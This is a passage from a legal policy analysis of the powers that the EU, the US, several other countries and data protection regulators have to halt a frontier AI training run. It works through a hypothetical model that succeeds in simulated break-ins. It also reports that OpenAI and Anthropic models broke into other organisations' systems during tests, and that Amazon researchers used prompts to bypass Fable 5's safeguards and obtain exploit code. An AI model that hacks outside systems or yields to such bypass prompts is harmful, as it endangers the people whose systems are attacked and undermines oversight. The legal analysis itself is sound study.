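The Commission's position is weakest against a company that has never placed a model on the EU market. The Act applies to providers that have done so, and this company can argue that it is not a provider. If it trains a model abroad and does not release it, the Commission has nobody to send an Article 93 request to. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but for a company's first model that is true only if the broad reading of the lifecycle succeeds.

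The company in the hypothetical case has released nothing, but it intends to sell in the EU. That intention changes its practical position more than its legal one. Its training run passes 10^25 operations on day 5, and the company planned from the beginning to use 20 times as many. The two-week notification period therefore probably started before the run did. By day 30 the Commission should know about the run and its size. It would not know about the simulated break-ins, because a notification only has to show that the model meets the threshold.

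If an employee reported the problem to the AI Office, it could invite the company to a structured dialogue, a formal conversation about internal testing and safeguards, and then request access to the checkpoint. If the company refused, a court would have to decide whether Article 92 applies to a model that is not yet for sale, and the run would continue in the meantime. The Commission's real leverage is its power over the finished model. It can warn the company that it will keep the model off the European market unless the company deals with the problem now. A company that expects a large part of its revenue from Europe may well stop the run, but one that could earn enough in the United States would not have to.

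### A successor to a model already on sale

Whether the exclusion for development before release covers a new training run depends on whether the run starts from a model already on the market. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the guidelines treat any later development by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, "never a new model". Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* gives the same account of work that follows the large pre-training run. So if a company spends months improving a model it already sells with reinforcement learning, the Commission can say that it is still the same model and that, because it is already on the market, the exclusion no longer applies.

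That is a good argument, and it would be most useful for reinforcement learning, since the model acts during that stage. The AI Office could evaluate the latest checkpoint. If it found a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission could ask for mitigation measures, which might include suspending the reinforcement learning until the company had fixed the test environment. The developer would answer that the improved version has never been on the market, regardless of how the guidelines classify it. It would add that the same-model rule exists to spare companies new paperwork for every update, and a court might accept both points.

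If the company instead starts a new pre-training run, a new lifecycle begins and the exclusion covers the run again. Oddly, this gives the Commission authority over a modest update to an old model but not over a company's most expensive and uncertain project, if the company starts that project from random weights.

A company with products on sale also has more to lose, which gives the Commission another way to secure a pause. Under Article 93, a provider of a model with systemic risk may offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission may make them binding by decision. A company facing a recall of its current model could offer to pause work on the next version, and the pause would become a legal obligation once the Commission accepted it. If the company broke it, the July regulation would let the Commission reopen any fine proceedings it had closed. This is probably the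 most realistic way for the Commission to obtain an enforceable halt, although it cannot impose one on a company that declines to offer it.

### A model that only the company uses

The Act applies to AI systems, as distinct from bare models, when someone puts them into service, which includes supplying a system for one's own use in the Union. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, therefore argues that the Act begins to apply once a company deploys a system internally. It adds that the Act might also cover a system running abroad if staff in the EU use its output.

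On this view, giving engineers in Paris a coding tool built on a checkpoint could bring the tool under the Act, though the hypothetical company's 200 engineers might all be in California. The duties on general-purpose models depend instead on placing the model on the market. Recital 97 slightly strengthens the Commission's case. As Bird & Bird note, if a company builds its own model into a system that it sells, the Act treats the model as being on the market too. But the same recital exempts a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, if nobody's rights are affected. A company would say that a coding assistant for its researchers is such a process. The Commission could reply that using the model to write the company's next product is essential to that product.

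Even if the Commission won this argument, its power would still be a power over use, so the company could comply by taking the tool away from the engineers while the main training run continued.

### Enforcement in 2026

The Commission has so far used its powers to request information. Shortly before those powers took effect, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. The July regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August.

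Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and concerned security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Hardwareluxx reported that OpenAI and Anthropic received questions after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can then evaluate a model.

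On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, what it could do about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. He answered that the Commission could assess models, demand that companies reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall" the models, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). He did not mention training, although he was describing the Commission's harshest measures and had reason to sound tough. A month later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the EU had sufficient tools against AI systems that escape control and that its rules cover the lifecycle of models, according to *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (Arab 48, 2026). Her statement is consistent with the broad reading, but the Commission has not tested that reading by trying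 to interrupt a training run.

### South Korea, China, Canada and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the lifecycle of AI systems trained with more than a set amount of compute, which the implementing decree puts at 10^26 operations (Article 32). Under Article 40, the Minister of Science and ICT may investigate a suspected breach and order the company to suspend or correct it. This power covers the violation, not necessarily the training run. If a developer had assessed no risks, the minister could order it to do so, and might argue that training should wait until it had. A developer that had done the assessment and chosen to continue would have strong grounds to contest an order to stop training. The Act also defines a developer as somebody who develops AI and provides it, so a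 company that has not yet released its first model could dispute that the law applies. The maximum fine for disobeying an order is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

China, like the EU, regulates services and research separately. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, let officials order a company to suspend a service if the company refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. They contain rules on training data, but Article 2 exempts organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

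China's trial measures on science and technology ethics review, in force since December 2023, apply to research before any product release. An institution whose AI research involves sensitive ethical questions must set up a review committee and obtain its approval. For listed activities, such as developing algorithmic models that can mobilise public opinion, outside experts conduct a second review. The committee must monitor the project after approving it and can call for a suspension if the risks change. A dangerous checkpoint result could well count as such a change. However, the committee usually belongs to the institution doing the research, so a company's own appointees would often decide whether to interrupt its training run.

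Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Section 17 would have let a minister order anyone responsible for a "high-impact system", including its developers, to stop using it or making it available if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that its use created a serious risk of imminent harm. The power did not cover training, which would have left the same gap as in the EU. Reinforcement learning might have been an exception, since a lawyer could have argued that it was use of the model.

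The United Kingdom has no statute on training frontier models. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them, depends on agreements with developers and cannot order anyone to stop training. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would bring large data centres under security regulation and let the Secretary of State give directions to regulated companies where national security requires it. A minister might try to use such a direction to shut down a data centre. But the bill is meant to protect computer systems from compromise, so a direction would be hard to justify against a training run that works as its owner intends.

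An older British law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, is more promising. It allows ministers to make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations can prohibit specified activities, which could include running a particular cluster of chips. Ministers must show that the need is urgent and that existing law is inadequate, and the regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. If a model were attacking hospitals from a British data centre, ministers could use these powers to order its developer to stop training. A simulated break-in that nobody has replicated would be unlikely to qualify.

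## Existing federal powers in the United States

Congress has never passed a law that lets a federal official stop a frontier training run. An administration that wanted to stop one would have to use an older statute written for another purpose, such as managing wartime industry, imposing sanctions or controlling exports of sensitive technology. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export rules to restrict access to Anthropic's two newest models, which were already on sale rather than in training, and Anthropic switched them off worldwide within hours.

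### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, a letter from the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's commentary *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

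The letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much this mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's position as David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described it. Sacks said the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

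Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration code, including several older and weaker ones. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic reported that Commerce's testers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

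Commerce relaxed the controls on 26 June by exempting certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos 5. On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal, as Spencer Fane pointed out.

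### The legal basis for the letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which require a licence for sending certain goods, software and technology abroad. BIS usually changes these rules by publishing new ones. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for a particular kind of transaction immediately and without public consultation. BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

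"Export" has a wider meaning in these regulations than in ordinary speech. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the same building, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The rule does not apply to releases to American citizens or lawful permanent residents.

Commerce relied on two provisions, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought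 the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern some factual basis, but it knew of no precedent for using that provision against every foreign person.

The main legal dispute is over whether a company exports a model by letting someone abroad use it. The customer sends a prompt and receives an answer, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members did not think existing law covered it.

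Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by distillation, training their own model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers this well with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, a chatbot session is probably not a controlled release just because the model could be copied through its answers.

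Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government. He thought some individual answers might count as controlled technology, such as those containing information needed to develop cyberattack tools that the regulations cover. This would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not be relied on to catch them, a factual question the two sides disputed. The theory also fits the letter poorly, because Commerce imposed the licence requirement on the two models and did not mention particular outputs.

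On 23 June a customer, Legion, sued in Washington to have the directive set aside, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. Legion is an American company that makes software for litigators, and some of its developers are Canadians who work in Canada. It told the court that losing Fable 5 had caused "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

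The court never decided the case. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims after the government rescinded the directive. Anthropic negotiated over the controls instead of suing. Commerce can therefore still rely on the theory behind the June letter, and a company that receives another letter would have to start the legal argument from the beginning.

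### Why export controls do not stop a training run

Export controls apply when something passes from one person or place to another. The June directive restricted who could have access to two finished models, but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. In the hypothetical case, an American company is training a model on its own machines in an American data centre. This transfers nothing to anyone, so a letter identical to the one Anthropic received would not require the company to stop.

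The Commerce Department would have more power over a training run that crossed a border. A developer that split its training between data centres in Texas and Norway, for example, would have to keep sending updated weights between them. Commerce could require a licence for those transfers and refuse to grant it, which might end the run in its existing form. The developer could still continue more slowly on the American machines alone.

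For a run that stays in the United States, the most promising use of export law is to restrict staff access. Commerce could send the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national receives the checkpoint, the training code or related technical information. Commerce would have a much better case for this than it had in June. Rozenshtein considers the weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, and the Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. A developer might compare weights to object code, since both are unreadable to people and run directly on a machine, but Commerce could answer that the weights contain nearly everything that makes the model valuable.

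Such a letter would affect the training team more than the model's other users, because the training team handles weights and source code directly. The roughly 200 engineers who use a copy of the checkpoint to write software might only send it prompts, in which case the dispute over remote access would arise again.

Whether the run would stop depends on how many of the people who keep it going are foreign nationals. A large run needs constant attention because hardware fails every few hours. If the company suddenly lost half of the engineers who know how to restart the machines, it might pause the run for safety, especially with only 90 minutes to comply, so Commerce could cause a short halt without ordering one.

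A training halt caused by restricting foreign employees' access probably would not last long. In June, a restriction on foreigners became a complete shutdown because Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign. An employer should be able to identify from its own records which employees are citizens or permanent residents. It could remove everyone else's access, rearrange shifts and resume training within days, although the work might be slower and less safe. Rozenshtein warned in June that a control on weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. That would be especially serious halfway through a run, when the company needs its safety researchers to repeat a test. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 controls after two weeks, which suggests that it may not want to keep such a restriction for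 long.

Section 744.6 of the regulations restricts activities as well as transfers. It requires Americans and American companies to obtain a licence before "supporting" certain work, such as the development of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the military-intelligence operations of particular countries. Support covers any service or employment that a person knows "may assist or benefit" such work, and BIS can send "is informed" letters under this rule too. If a developer were training a model under contract for a foreign military-intelligence agency, Commerce could use the rule to make it stop. The rule would be very hard to use against a company building a general-purpose model for ordinary customers, because the company would need to know that its work might help one of the listed activities.

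Commerce might have more success by bargaining. It could threaten to restrict a developer's current model unless the developer paused training on the next one. A developer with models on sale has a lot to lose from another letter like the one in June, and Anthropic has already shown that a company may prefer to make commitments rather than fight. The company could challenge the restriction in court, where the remote-access argument would favour it, but it might lose weeks of revenue while it waited for a ruling. The threat would have little effect on a company with nothing yet on sale, like the one in the hypothetical case.

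*The Fable Fiasco*, a critique from the free-market R Street Institute, argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. This is a fair criticism of using export controls to restrict access to software. A frontier training run has a physical chokepoint because it depends on thousands of chips in a known building, but export law gives the Commerce Department no general authority over how an American company uses chips it already owns in the United States.

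### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to let the President direct private industry for "national defense", and has since broadened the definition of that term several times. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, ranks the Act first among the laws the government could use to oversee frontier AI. But Congress renews the Act only for limited periods. The 2019 renewal ran until September 2025, so using these powers now would depend on a later extension.

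The government has already used the Defense Production Act to obtain information about training. Section 705 lets the President collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". In 2023 President Biden relied on the Act in Executive Order 14110 to make developers report on the training of powerful models, the security of their weights and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. By late January 2024 the Commerce Department was requiring companies to report. President Trump revoked the order a year later.

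Some critics said that Biden had misused a law about production to restrict an industry. The memorandum calls that objection legally dubious but notes that the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off industry surveys and that open-ended reporting was unusual. A demand for the results of a single checkpoint test would be more modest than open-ended reporting. In the hypothetical case, officials who heard a rumour about the simulated break-ins could use section 705 to demand the records of all 20 attempts. They would learn what the company knows, but the run would continue.

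Title I of the Act is more forceful. Under its priorities power, the government can give a contract a rating that obliges the supplier to fulfil it before unrated work. Suppose a federal agency urgently needs thousands of chips to find and repair flaws during a large cyberattack. It could place a rated order for computing time with a cloud provider, and the provider might have to take machines from a developer's training run to fulfil it.

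This would stop the run only as a side effect. The government would need a real use for the chips and would have to pay for them. For a cluster like the one in the hypothetical case, where 100 days of training cost well over $100 million, the bill could exceed $1 million a day. The developer would keep its checkpoint and could resume on other machines. If it owned the data centre and did not sell computing, it could also argue that it offered no service for the government to prioritize.

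Title I also lets the President allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence. The memorandum describes two ways of using Title I as a limited licensing system. The government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met safety requirements, or order companies that did not meet them to prioritise other work over developing dangerous models. Such an order, issued on day 30, would be the closest thing to a halt order that existing federal law might support.

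The memorandum calls this use of Title I "unprecedentedly aggressive" and unlikely. No administration has used the allocations power since the end of the Cold War. During the Covid-19 pandemic, federal agencies used the priorities power in the Act's traditional way, to get more masks and ventilators and to speed up vaccine development. Ordering a company to stop making something would do the opposite, and a judge might doubt that Congress intended to grant such a large power in such general words.

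The government would have a better argument during a real emergency, because official guidance says that both Title I powers can help to prevent or respond to cyberattacks. If a model in training were attacking hospitals, a judge might well accept that an order putting the run behind all other work served the national defence. The same order would be much harder to defend if it were based on 6 successes in 20 simulated attempts.

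The Act could also support a voluntary halt. Competing companies that agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law. Section 708 gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they act under a voluntary agreement approved by the President, and the memorandum suggests that such an agreement could cover a pause in training or limits on the growth of training runs. This might help if each company were willing to stop only when its rivals did, but it could not force an unwilling company to join.

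### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the main legal basis for American economic sanctions. The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The President may then block or regulate a wide range of transactions involving foreign countries and their nationals, including dealings in property they have an interest in.

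Both conditions are hard to meet for an order against a domestic training run. In the hypothetical case, the danger comes from a model that an American company is building at home. Officials could say that foreign spies might steal the checkpoint, but that threat would justify better security more than a halt. To satisfy the other condition, the government would have to find a foreign interest in the run, perhaps a foreign investor's stake in the company or a foreign lender's claim on its chips. A court could easily see this as a pretext if that interest had nothing to do with the danger.

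IEEPA is probably one of the weakest existing powers against an American company's training run, but the strongest against a foreign company's run on American soil. For example, if a company linked to a hostile government rented an American data centre to train a model, the President could declare an emergency over that threat and prohibit the provider from dealing with the customer. The provider would then have to cut off the computing power, which would stop the run. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so such an order would have some precedent.

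The Harvard Law Review essay judged IEEPA a shakier basis than the export regulations, even for the June directive. Treasury's sanctions office has no close equivalent of the "is informed" letter. IEEPA also has an exception, the Berman Amendment, that bars the government from using it to control "informational materials". Legion argued in its complaint that Fable 5 and its answers fell within this category. The exception would probably matter less to a halt in training, because the company is not sending the half-trained model or its answers to anyone.

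The memorandum also covers the Federal Trade Commission, which has ordered companies to delete models because of how they obtained their data, not because of any danger the models posed. It assesses whether existing powers could provide a complete system for tracking and licensing frontier AI, and concludes that they could not.

### An executive order, an accord and a task force

The Trump administration took three other steps on advanced AI in 2026, and none of them created a power to stop training.

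Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order's aims as protecting federal systems against AI-enabled risks and working with companies on AI security. The order lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, so that officials can test it for advanced cyber abilities and other national security concerns. It also told officials to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The order expressly disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models, so developers do not need permission under the order to train or release a model.

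The disclaimer did not prevent Commerce from using export law against Anthropic ten days later, because that power comes from a statute. The law firm HSF Kramer questioned how voluntary the review could be when a company that opted out might face last-minute export controls. Later in June, OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 release to a small group of partners at the government's request. Such pressure concerns the release of finished models, and the order's review period also comes just before release, when a training run is usually over or nearly so.

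Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, the accord calls for risk assessments, outside reviews and internal checks on what models can do, but signing was voluntary and the agreement seems to have no legal force. An outside reviewer might discover a dangerous checkpoint before the government did and urge the company to stop training, but officials could not use the accord to compel the company if it refused.

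On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. The Secretary of Commerce, who signed the June letter, is not among them. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reported that the group will examine how agencies learn of breaches and other AI failures, and recommend better ways to respond, including by using existing government powers. It has 120 days to deliver its report, so the deadline would be around the start of February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

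The group could recommend using one of the older statutes against a training run, but the agency that holds the power would still have to act. Clayton seems unlikely to ask for this. In a television interview on 30 September, he rejected a pause in developing more advanced models, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He said that existing consumer protection and product liability laws could deal with harms from AI. Product liability usually requires that a product has injured somebody, and on day 30 the company in the hypothetical case has not yet sold a product.

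## Orders that stopped training on personal data

Data protection authorities have already made companies interrupt AI training. In the summer of 2024 Brazil's authority stopped Meta from training its models on Brazilians' posts, and Ireland's went to court over the data that X was using to train its chatbot, Grok. Both acted because the companies seemed to have no right to use the data in that way, and neither argued that the models were dangerous. Their power is fast and well tested, but it covers the data and not the training run itself, so a developer barred from using one set of data can usually continue with another.

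### Brazil's suspension of Meta

Meta's revised privacy policy for Brazil, which took effect on 26 June 2024, allowed it to train generative AI on what people had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. The national data protection authority, the ANPD, opened an inspection on its own initiative and on 2 July ordered Meta to stop processing personal data for this purpose immediately. The order covered all of Meta's products and extended to people who did not use them, according to the law firm Campos Thomaz (2024). Meta faced a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it failed to comply, and a company officer had to sign a declaration that the processing had stopped.

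The ANPD could act without first proving that Meta had broken the law. It found several potential violations and an "imminent risk of serious and irreparable or difficult-to-repair damage" to people's rights, as quoted in BOOM's *Meta Faces Suspension Of AI Privacy Policy In Brazil*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* sets out the authority's reasons. People who had posted for family and friends, sometimes years earlier, could not have expected Meta to train AI on their posts. Meta had not notified its Brazilian users directly, and they had to go through eight steps to reach the opt-out form. The policy also lacked safeguards for children's data.

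Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July the authority upheld the suspension but gave Meta longer to certify compliance, because confirming a full stop within five working days was "technically unfeasible". It did not explain why. Engineers can halt a training computation quickly, so the difficulty may have been tracing one country's data through Meta's systems.

The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August, after 59 days. By then Meta had agreed to notify users at least 30 days before any new processing, to make opting out easier and to replace identifying details in the data during pre-training. The ban on using data from people under 18 remained. The suspension was in effect a hold order with conditions that Meta could meet. Fines for the 59 days would have come to roughly half a million dollars, a trivial amount for a company of Meta's size. It is unclear how much training the order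 interrupted. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the decisions leave open whether Meta had already trained on Brazilian data, and what would happen to that data if it had.

### Bans under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives national authorities a similar power. Under Article 58(2)(f), an authority may temporarily or permanently limit or ban the processing of personal data. "Processing" covers almost anything a company does with data, including training a model on it. The AI Act's exclusion for development does not limit this power. A company that defies a ban risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

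The ordinary procedure is slow for a company that operates across the EU. The authority in the country where the company has its European headquarters takes the lead. For Meta and X, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The lead authority normally has to send a draft decision to its counterparts and deal with their objections before it can impose a ban.

Article 66 offers a quicker route in exceptional circumstances. If an authority sees an urgent need to protect people's rights, it can immediately adopt provisional measures, but only for its own territory and for no more than three months. A German authority acting alone could therefore stop a company from training on the data of people in Germany, but the company could go on training with everyone else's. For final measures, an authority can request an urgent binding decision from the European Data Protection Board, which brings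 the national authorities together and has two weeks to respond.

### X in the Irish High Court

X started using its European users' public posts to train Grok in May 2024. The Data Protection Commission asked the company to stop, or to delay the launch of the next version of Grok, and X refused, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024). In August the Commission made its first application to the High Court under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which lets it ask a judge to suspend, restrict or prohibit processing when the need is urgent.

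The Commission asked for an order covering the use of X users' personal data to develop any of the company's AI systems. X called this "draconian" and said it would prevent the company from running essential functions of its platform in Europe. But on 8 August, within days of the application, X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. The judge, Leonie Reynolds, said she was satisfied that the case was urgent. In remarks published by the Data Protection Commission (2024), she noted that X had introduced some safeguards only months after the processing began, and that it was already training on the data. On 4 September X made its undertaking permanent and told the court it had deleted the data. The judge struck out the case without ruling on whether X had broken the law.

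This case came closer than any other privacy case to interrupting a training run midway, because X was already training on the posts. After being sued, but before any judgment, X promised to delete the posts and not to process them. The reported terms did not require X to delete any model trained on them, and it could keep developing Grok with other data.

### Meta's European pause and the Cologne ruling

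Meta's longest interruption followed an informal request. In March 2024 the company told the Irish regulator that it wanted to train on the public posts of adults in Europe, and it planned to begin on 26 June. On 6 June the privacy group noyb announced complaints in 11 countries asking the authorities to use Article 66. The Irish regulator asked for a delay, and Meta postponed its plans before training on the posts had begun. Training started 11 months later, on 27 May 2025.

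Regulators spent part of that time working out their own position. The Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion in September 2024 and received it on 17 December. Meta then revised its plan. The new version included a right to object and measures to remove identifying details from the data. The Irish authority did not ban it, but told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards were working.

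Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia, applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on 12 May 2025 for an injunction to stop Meta's training before it started, backed by penalties of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court refused on 23 May. Meta was relying on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that allows a company to process data without consent if the processing is necessary for a legitimate purpose and people's rights do not outweigh that purpose. Because these were emergency proceedings, Meta only had to show it was slightly more likely than not that it needed the data. The judges accepted that Meta had no equally effective alternative. They also gave weight to the posts already being public and to users having about six weeks to object.

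When the court weighed the consequences for users, it considered only the effects of training on their data. It set aside harms the model might cause later, such as disinformation and manipulation, because they were not yet foreseeable enough and people could bring separate claims over them. This was sensible for a privacy complaint about social media posts, but it suggests that a plaintiff with evidence of a dangerous capability would struggle to get the same court to consider it under the GDPR. The judges also acknowledged that Meta could only partly remove data from a model after training. That is a strong reason to decide such cases before a run begins, although it did not change the result in this one.

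In *AI hot mess*, the law professor Pesch (2025) called the court's reasoning fundamentally flawed and asked, without answering, whether pressure not to interfere with AI had influenced the judges. She criticised them for relying on informal statements by a Meta manager and on a one-page press release that the Irish regulator had issued the night before the hearing. Two people at the hearing told her that the court had suggested delaying the training by two or three months, or starting with data from only one of Meta's platforms, and that Meta had rejected both ideas. One was involved on the plaintiff's side, but Pesch says that the other was an independent observer and that their accounts agreed. If they are right, the judges considered something close to a hold order and decided the next day that they had no legal ground for one.

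The ruling also ended the most serious attempt to use Article 66. Hamburg's data protection commissioner had planned to bar Meta from training on the data of people in Germany for at least three more months, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). He dropped the plan on 27 May, the day Meta began training, citing the judgment and the need for a consistent European position.

A month later a Dutch foundation, SOMI, asked another German court, in Schleswig-Holstein, to stop Meta's training, which had begun by then. The court dismissed the application on 12 August. It held that the matter was not urgent because SOMI had known of Meta's plans since April. Pesch objected that a continuing violation differs from a planned one, and that Meta had kept changing its description of its plans. Her objection seems right for a long training run, where the most important facts may emerge only after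 the start. Under the Schleswig approach, a plaintiff who waits to see what a run produces may lose the chance to get an emergency order.

### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further than the Brazilian and European authorities by ordering companies to delete models as well as data. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data, to delete any algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data. In January 2021 Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, agreed in a settlement with the FTC to destroy all models developed even partly with unlawfully collected user data. It had 90 days to do so and reported a year later that it had complied, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). CyberScoop counted five cases of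 this kind from 2019 up to the FTC's proposed settlements with Amazon. One of those settlements required Amazon's camera company, Ring, to delete algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed.

For a frontier developer, an order in these terms would be much worse than the undertaking X gave in Dublin. The company would have to remove the offending data and go back to a checkpoint saved before training used it, because any later checkpoint would be partly a product of that data. Developers often mix their sources throughout pre-training, so there might be no such checkpoint, in which case the company would have to start again.

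The FTC has used this remedy to punish past violations, not to stop a run quickly, and the models in these cases cost far less than a frontier model. The agency also seems to be becoming less willing to use it. In 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a maker of AI writing tools, because the order burdened innovation, as described in Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*. In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador called the deletion of data and algorithms "the more extreme measures", according to Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*.

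### Training on other data

A developer's easiest response to a data ban is to train on other data. How easily it can do this depends on how well it can separate the forbidden data from the rest. Meta knows which country an account belongs to, so it can leave out Brazilian users, even if it needs more than a week to confirm that it has done so. Text copied from the open web usually has no reliable label showing where the people it mentions live. A ban on using one country's personal data could therefore affect the whole dataset, much as the American order against foreign users led Anthropic to switch off its models for everyone.

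Replacing the data may not be enough to comply if the model's weights also count as personal data. Researchers have extracted names and contact details from trained models, so a regulator could argue that a company still processes that information whenever it trains or runs the model. Hamburg's data protection commissioner rejected the view that weights are personal data in a July 2024 discussion paper, then abandoned his position at the Cologne hearing, according to Pesch. If courts accepted that view, a ban under Article 58 could cover the checkpoint as well as the dataset, which would bring it much closer to stopping a run.

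Privacy law is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because a model that learns by solving programming problems, with an automatic check on each answer, may need no new personal data. Privacy law is therefore least useful at the stage when the model is acting and may have access to outside systems. Copyright law has a similar limitation, although a Munich court ruled in 2025 that Germany's exception for text and data mining does not cover copying during training itself (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). That ruling is under appeal.

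Regulators sometimes consider what a model can do as well as the data used to train it. A 2026 document on Grok by ANPD staff describes two sources of risk: the volume of personal data used in training, and the system's ability to generate realistic images, voices and other content about identifiable people. Data protection law covers the second risk only because the output concerns real people, so the same reasoning would not extend to a model's ability to find flaws in software.

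### A privacy order against the hypothetical run

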